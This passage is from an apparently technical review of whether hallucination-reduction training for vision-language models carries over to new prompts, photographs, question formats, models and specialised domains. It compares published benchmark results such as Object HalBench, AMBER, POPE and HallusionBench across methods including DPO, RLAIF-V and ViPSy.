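Yu and colleagues checked that none of Object HalBench's eight prompts appeared among their training prompts, but the two sets are still very similar. One of the 16 description prompts used in training asks for "an intricate description of every entity in the image", and one of the test prompts asks for "an intricate description of the image, capturing its visual elements". The test therefore covers new wording of a request the model saw in training. Gunjal and colleagues reused prompts from their own dataset, so their test covers new images but not new prompts.

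Switching from a detailed request to a brief one would be a harder test, since it can change a model's hallucination rate more than training does. AMBER's only description prompt is "Describe this image.", while Object HalBench's prompts ask for detail. Comparing results on the two benchmarks gives some idea of whether the gains persist across these prompts, although the benchmarks also use different photographs.

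### New photographs

Many of these studies use COCO photographs for both training and testing. Gunjal and colleagues took all 4,000 images in their dataset from COCO's 2014 validation set, using 3,200 for training and 800 for development. They chose 50 other COCO validation images for the human evaluation. In Yu and colleagues' work, the VQAv2 tuning used COCO photographs, and Object HalBench consists of 300 COCO validation images. POPE's standard version also uses COCO.

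Many of HSA-DPO's training images came from Visual Genome, which isn't an independent source either, because its creators took its photographs from COCO's image pool. Testing a model on COCO after training it on Visual Genome therefore uses the same kind of photograph, and may reuse some of the same photographs unless researchers remove duplicates.

MMHal-Bench and AMBER use other images. MHumanEval combines 50 COCO photographs with MMHal-Bench's 96 images from OpenImages. By the subtraction used earlier, training on corrections after VQAv2 tuning reduced the number of hallucinated responses by 8 for the COCO photographs and by 6 for the OpenImages ones. The smaller reduction for OpenImages could reflect weaker transfer to new photographs or the difference in task, since the COCO samples are all requests for descriptions and the OpenImages samples are questions.

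Comparing Object HalBench with AMBER is more informative because models write descriptions for both. The table shows how far training lowered the response-level hallucination rate on each benchmark, relative to the model's original rate. The first row comes from the experiment by Fu and colleagues described earlier, and the second from Alqahtani and colleagues. The others come from *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026), which compares its method, ViPSy, with earlier ones.

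| Training | Model | Relative fall, Object HalBench | Relative fall, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human corrections, plain DPO | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 22% | 20% |
| AI corrections, plain DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 29% | 30% |
| RLAIF-V | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83% | 57% |
| OPA-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83% | 63% |
| ViPSy | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 92% | 74% |

In the first two rows, plain DPO on corrections helped about as much on AMBER's photographs as on COCO's, so its modest gains don't seem to depend on familiar pictures or on requests for detail.

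The methods with the largest gains did noticeably better on COCO than on AMBER. So did all eight methods in Nam and Jeong's comparison that train on pairs of responses and lowered the 7B model's hallucination rate on Object HalBench. Part of their advantage may be specific to COCO's photographs and 80 object categories. However, AMBER also uses a different prompt and list of objects, and either could make its remaining errors harder to remove.

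### Scenes where an object is expected

A model can also fail on a familiar kind of photograph if it reports what usually appears in such a scene. Yu and colleagues' scene test, described earlier, measures how much more often models hallucinate common objects in scenes where those objects are typical. The table averages the results over living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and streets. The last column shows the hallucination rate in matching scenes divided by the rate across all images.

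| Model | All images | Matching scenes | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.8% | 31.0% | 9.2 points | 1.42 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 18.3% | 23.5% | 5.2 points | 1.28 |
| Qwen-VL | 21.3% | 26.2% | 5.0 points | 1.23 |
| GPT-4V | 5.7% | 10.8% | 5.0 points | 1.88 |
| RLHF-V | 3.9% | 5.6% | 1.7 points | 1.43 |

Yu and colleagues judge the models by the absolute increase in hallucination rate, which makes RLHF-V the most robust, ahead of GPT-4V. But RLHF-V's relative increase is about the same as LLaVA-1.5's, so its small absolute increase mostly reflects a lower overall rate. By relative increase, RLHF-V is also less robust than LLaVA-RLHF and Qwen-VL.

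The difference is still the better measure for users, because it counts the extra errors they will see. The ratio is more useful for checking whether training weakened the model's tendency to infer objects from the scene, and it provides no evidence that training did. Yu and colleagues didn't include Muffin in this test, so we don't know whether the ratio was higher before training.

RLHF-V did better than GPT-4V by both measures on average, but not in every scene. In street scenes, RLHF-V's rate doubled from 2.3% to 4.6%, while GPT-4V's rose from 4.2% to 4.6%. GPT-4V's poor average comes mostly from living rooms, where its rate rose from 8.2% to 19.4%, and bathrooms, where it rose from 5.9% to 13.3%. Each scene accounts for only some of the 300 photographs, so the figures for single scenes are imprecise.

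### Other kinds of error

The evidence is strongest for object errors because they are the easiest to count. MHumanEval's annotators label errors as objects, positions, numbers or "others", so wrong colours and other attributes fall under "others". A tenth of Yu and colleagues' corrections concerned attributes, but they give no separate rate for "others", so their results don't show whether training on those corrections reduced attribute errors.

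Research on the inner workings of these models suggests that attribute errors may need separate attention. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 questions per model from POPE's adversarial split to look for the parts of five models that contribute to false claims about objects.

Their method, activation patching, has three steps. The model first answers a question normally. It then answers again with so much noise added to the visual information that its accuracy drops to chance. Finally, the researchers repeat the noisy run but restore one component's output from the normal run. A component here is the attention module or the feed-forward module of a single layer. Its indirect effect is

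$$\text{IE}=\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupt}},\qquad \Delta=\text{score of the right answer}-\text{score of the wrong answer}.$$

If $\Delta$ is −1 in the noisy run and 0.5 after the researchers restore a component, the indirect effect is 1.5, and that component matters a lot for the right answer. Liu, Zhong and colleagues compared these effects between questions the model got right and questions where it falsely reported an object. They call the components with a clearly larger effect on correct answers the visual grounding pathway, and those with a clearly larger effect on hallucinated answers the hallucination pathway.

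They then weakened the hallucination pathway by multiplying its components' outputs by a number below 1, usually 0.25 or 0.5. They chose the settings on 100 questions and tested them on 400 others. False "yes" answers fell by 40% to 76%, depending on the model, and accuracy fell by no more than 2 points. Weakening the same number of randomly chosen components instead tended to make hallucination slightly worse.

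Next, they kept the same components and settings and tested the models on AMBER's yes-or-no questions.

| AMBER questions about | Models that clearly improved | Relative fall in hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| whether an object is there | 4 of 5 | 10% to 42% |
| relations between objects | 3 of 5 | 36% to 47% |
| attributes | 2 of 5 | 17% and 23% |

Liu, Zhong and colleagues suggest that object and relation errors come mainly from language habits, while attribute errors may come from imprecise vision. This is plausible, since language habits may lead a model to place a cup on a table but are less likely to favour a particular colour. A general shift towards answering "no" is a less likely explanation, at least for Qwen3-VL, which improved on relations but not on attributes.

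AMBER's relation questions, however, cover only whether two objects touch. The intervention also isn't a form of training, and the researchers say it isn't ready to use as a remedy. HSA-DPO's results don't fully fit the pattern either, because it reduced relation errors less than other errors, though few of its training pairs contained relation errors. The safest conclusion is that fixing invented objects may not fix wrong colours, so correction data should include enough examples of both.

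### From descriptions to questions

Most corrections concern descriptions, but people also ask direct questions about images. Alqahtani and colleagues tested both tasks after training LLaVA-1.5-7B on the AI-corrected pairs released for HSA-DPO. The two "margin" versions use their severity-based loss and only the pairs that passed a check by AI judges. The judges were given written criteria for both versions, plus two examples for one of them.

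| Training | Object HalBench, response-level rate | AMBER, response-level rate | Coverage on AMBER | POPE F1, adversarial split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 35.9% | 51.7% | 84.18% |
| Plain DPO | 37.7% | 25.2% | 49.9% | 83.88% |
| HSA-DPO | 38.0% | 25.1% | 50.0% | 83.91% |
| Margin, criteria only | 36.0% | 25.5% | 49.6% | 83.87% |
| Margin, with examples | 40.3% | 26.9% | 50.4% | no valid result |

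All four trained models hallucinated much less in descriptions, but their coverage fell slightly. None of the three with a valid POPE score answered questions better than the original. The differences in F1 are tiny, and Alqahtani and colleagues trained each model only once, so the results are weak evidence of a decline.

The published precision and recall are more informative than the F1. Over the split's 3,000 questions, they imply that plain DPO removed about 12 false "yes" answers and added about 16 false "no" answers. The share of "yes" answers fell from 44.0% to 43.1%. Training therefore made the model slightly less likely to say that an object was there, but no better at distinguishing present objects from absent ones. Lee found a larger shift of the same kind in RLAIF-V.

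The human corrections did better on a different test. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues described earlier, plain DPO on the RLHF-V data raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions by almost 6 points. Training on corrected responses can therefore improve answers to questions. But without knowing how the "yes" and "no" answers each changed, we can't tell whether the model got better at checking the picture or became more willing to say "no".

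The corrections don't seem to affect short answers to ordinary questions. Yu and colleagues' model scored 80.0% on VQAv2 after tuning on that dataset, and still scored 80.0% after training on corrections with either plain DPO or DDPO. This is reassuring, since most of the corrections were to long responses.

Nam and Jeong tested models on a wider range of tasks. MMVP uses pairs of images that look different to people but that CLIP, a widely used image encoder, represents almost identically. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers the questions about both images correctly. CV-Bench has 2,638 questions about position, number, depth and distance. MMStar covers perception and reasoning. The table gives accuracy, except in the second column, which gives the hallucination rate.

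| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench, response-level rate | MMStar | MMVP | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 33.4% | 23.3% | 61.9% |
| HA-DPO | 39.0% | 32.7% | 22.6% | 61.4% |
| OPA-DPO | 8.6% | 32.8% | 28.0% | 59.5% |
| RLAIF-V | 8.6% | 34.0% | 24.0% | 42.4% |
| ViPSy | 4.0% | 35.4% | 30.6% | 64.4% |

A low hallucination rate in descriptions was a poor predictor of performance on other tasks. OPA-DPO and RLAIF-V had the same rate on Object HalBench, but RLAIF-V lost almost 20 points on CV-Bench, while OPA-DPO lost about 2. RLAIF-V's score on MMStar rose slightly, so the training can't have damaged its vision on every task. The model may have had trouble with the form of CV-Bench's questions, but accuracy alone can't confirm this.

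LLaVA-RLHF, the model trained on human rankings, did far worse, scoring 20.1% on MMStar and 27.8% on CV-Bench. Random guessing on four-option questions would give 25%, so 20.1% suggests that the model often failed to answer in the expected form. Its developers also used different instruction data, so the rankings may not explain the low scores.

ViPSy improved on all three tests. The relative gain on MMVP is large, but LLaVA-1.5-7B started slightly below chance. Each MMVP question has two options, so guessing would get a quarter of the pairs right. The gains on MMStar and CV-Bench were 2.0 and 2.5 points, which is at least evidence that preference training can reduce hallucinations in descriptions without making a model worse at other visual tasks.

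### Other models

Ding, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MHSA*, say that the improvements from training depend heavily on the training data, so each new model or domain may need another expensive round of training. They use this to argue for their own method, which adjusts a model's attention without changing its weights. The evidence partly supports them. Repeating a method on a new model has usually worked, but reusing data from an old model has worked less well.

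Yu and colleagues reused their corrections, most of which concerned Muffin's mistakes, on the original LLaVA. The number of hallucinations fell by 13.8% and the hallucination rate by 5.9%, both in relative terms. If they measured this on MHumanEval, where LLaVA's hallucination rate started at 80.8%, about seven fewer of its 146 responses contained an error. For comparison, the corrections lowered the hallucination rate of the VQAv2-tuned Muffin by 14.7%.

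Applying the RLHF-V method to stronger base models produced OmniLMM-12B, which had a mention-level hallucination rate of 4.5% on Object HalBench, compared with 7.5% for RLHF-V. The rate before training isn't reported, so it isn't clear how much the corrections contributed. As described earlier, later experiments with the published corrections showed clear gains for LLaVA-1.6 in descriptions and almost none for Qwen2-VL with plain DPO.

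ViPSy provides a more controlled test of whether data from one model can help another. It builds preference pairs in the following way:

1. The model being trained writes eight captions for a photograph, and an image generator makes a new picture from each caption.
2. A larger vision-language model compares each new picture with the photograph and lists the objects they share. It then combines the eight lists into one set of hints.
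3. The model being trained describes the photograph eight times with the help of the hints.
4. The larger model picks the description that best fits the photograph and the one that fits it worst.

The first two steps are based on the idea that an object that keeps reappearing is probably in the photograph. DPO then trains the model on about 7,000 such pairs without showing it the hints. The photographs come from Visual Genome.

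To test the role of the model's own text, Nam and Jeong had other models write the eight descriptions in step 3 and kept everything else the same. They then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the resulting pairs.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Object HalBench, response-level rate | AMBER, response-level rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 51.3% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 30.6% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
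| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 21.6% | 18.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B itself | 4.0% | 9.6% |

Even the least effective set of descriptions from the other models lowered the hallucination rate on Object HalBench by 40%. But LLaVA's own descriptions worked far better, although all three other models are much stronger. This fits the idea that a model learns most from its own mistakes. Whole descriptions from another model also differ in style and detail, so the gap would probably be smaller for human corrections, which keep most of the original wording. One exception is RLAIF-V's feedback on OmniLMM's responses, which transferred well to LLaVA-1.5.

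Nam and Jeong then repeated the whole process on newer models, building new pairs from each model's own descriptions.

| Model | Object HalBench, before and after | AMBER, before and after | MMStar, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.0% and 7.6% | 26.4% and 23.3% | 59.8% and 61.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 11.6% and 9.6% | 8.3% and 7.8% | 48.3% and 48.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.3% and 7.3% | 24.6% and 17.3% | 66.3% and 67.9% |
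| Kimi-VL-A3B | 5.6% and 5.0% | 38.8% and 29.4% | 49.5% and 52.2% |

All four models hallucinated less, so the method isn't specific to LLaVA, but their gains were much smaller than LLaVA's. If Object HalBench had its usual 300 images, the changes there amount to two to six responses, which could be chance. On AMBER, which has about 1,000 images, the improvements for InternVL3.5 and Kimi-VL are unlikely to be due to chance. Nam and Jeong don't report AMBER's coverage score, so some of the improvement may come from the models mentioning fewer objects.

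These results also show that people can repeat the procedure, but they don't show that data collected for one model will work for the next. This matters more for human corrections than for ViPSy, because people would have to correct another set of responses for each new model.

### Reusing a reward model

A reward model might be easier to reuse than corrections because it can score any text. Gunjal and colleagues trained theirs only on InstructBLIP's descriptions, then used it to choose the best of 16 responses from LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl, without training either model. The table gives the share of inaccurate words, measured as before.

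| Model | Ordinary response | Best of 16 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 29.0% | 18.0% | 38% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 52.4% | 29.3% | 44% |
| LLaVA | 19.5% | 16.6% | 15% |

The abstract gives a 57% reduction for mPLUG-Owl, but the figures in the results table imply 44%. By either figure, the reward model helped mPLUG-Owl at least as much as the model whose errors it had learned from. LLaVA gained less, and with only 50 test images, its fall of 2.9 points may be partly chance. LLaVA also started with the fewest errors, so there were fewer to remove.

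The reward model seems to have missed more of LLaVA's errors than InstructBLIP's, perhaps because LLaVA's were unlike the ones in its training data. It gave LLaVA's selected responses an average score of 0.159 and InstructBLIP's best-of-64 responses a score of 0.26, where lower is better. But people found errors in 16.6% of LLaVA's words and only 13% of InstructBLIP's. Before relying on a reward model for a new model's text, developers should have people check a sample of its choices.

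### Other training settings

Results can also change when other researchers reuse the same pairs with a different setup. Xiao and colleagues reported that HSA-DPO cut the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 46.3% to 5.3%. Alqahtani and colleagues used the released pairs and the same kind of severity weighting, but their rate fell only from 53.0% to 38.0%. They trained the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 for one pass through the data with a low learning rate, whereas Xiao and colleagues used the 13B version.

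Part of the gap may also come from differences in how the two groups ran the test. Alqahtani and colleagues warn that their local scores may not match published ones. Still, the gap is far larger than most differences between competing methods. A developer who applies published corrections to a new model can't assume they will get the published improvement without tuning the training settings.

### Charts, documents, medical images and video

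Nearly all of this evidence comes from everyday photographs. Yu and colleagues, Alqahtani and colleagues, and Gunjal and colleagues report no separate results for medical images, charts, documents or video, so their experiments can't show whether training on corrected descriptions of photographs would help with an X-ray or an invoice.

HallusionBench provides some indirect evidence. It has 1,129 yes-or-no questions about 346 images, which include charts, tables, maps, text, mathematical figures, optical illusions and sequences of video frames. ViPSy trained only on descriptions of Visual Genome photographs, so any gain on these images would show transfer to a new domain.

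| Model | HallusionBench accuracy before ViPSy | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.8% | 48.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 50.8% | 54.6% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 56.0% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.7% | 60.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.2% | 65.4% |

All six models improved, by between 1.2 and 3.8 points. The consistency is encouraging, but Nam and Jeong report only overall accuracy, so the gains could come entirely from optical illusions or posters, with no improvement on charts or tables. Random guessing would get about half of the questions right, so LLaVA-1.5's scores are especially weak evidence that it understood the images.

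Results from other training methods are less consistent. RLAIF-V, which also trains models mainly to avoid false claims in their responses, lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on HallusionBench from 46.8% to 35.1% in the same comparison. In the earlier results from Gu and colleagues, training on human corrections lowered that model's accuracy with plain DPO and raised it slightly with DDPO.

Nam and Jeong also tested whether ViPSy had improved LLaVA's image encoder, which they trained along with the rest of the model. They froze the encoder and trained a simple classifier on its output, using two, four or eight labelled images per class. With eight, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, rose from 59.3% to 60.0%. When the classifier had to label pictures of written sentences as positive or negative, accuracy rose from 50.1% to 50.9%, but guessing would score about 50%, so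 this isn't evidence that the encoder reads better.

Complex reasoning, spatial understanding and specialised domains remain underexplored. MMStar includes some questions about logic, mathematics and science, but its overall score can't show whether a model makes fewer errors over a long chain of reasoning about an image. MiniCPM-V 4.5's developers extended RLAIF-V to video, but that doesn't show that training on photographs reduces errors about video.

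The gains would probably carry over only partly to specialised images. The model might still avoid uncertain claims, but learning which objects it tends to invent in street scenes won't help it with an X-ray. If the image encoder can't pick out a hairline fracture, training on corrected descriptions of streets and kitchens won't change that. Caution could also be harmful if it made the model leave out a real finding. Radiologists could test this by marking one model's responses before and after training on corrected descriptions of photographs, counting missed findings as well as invented ones.
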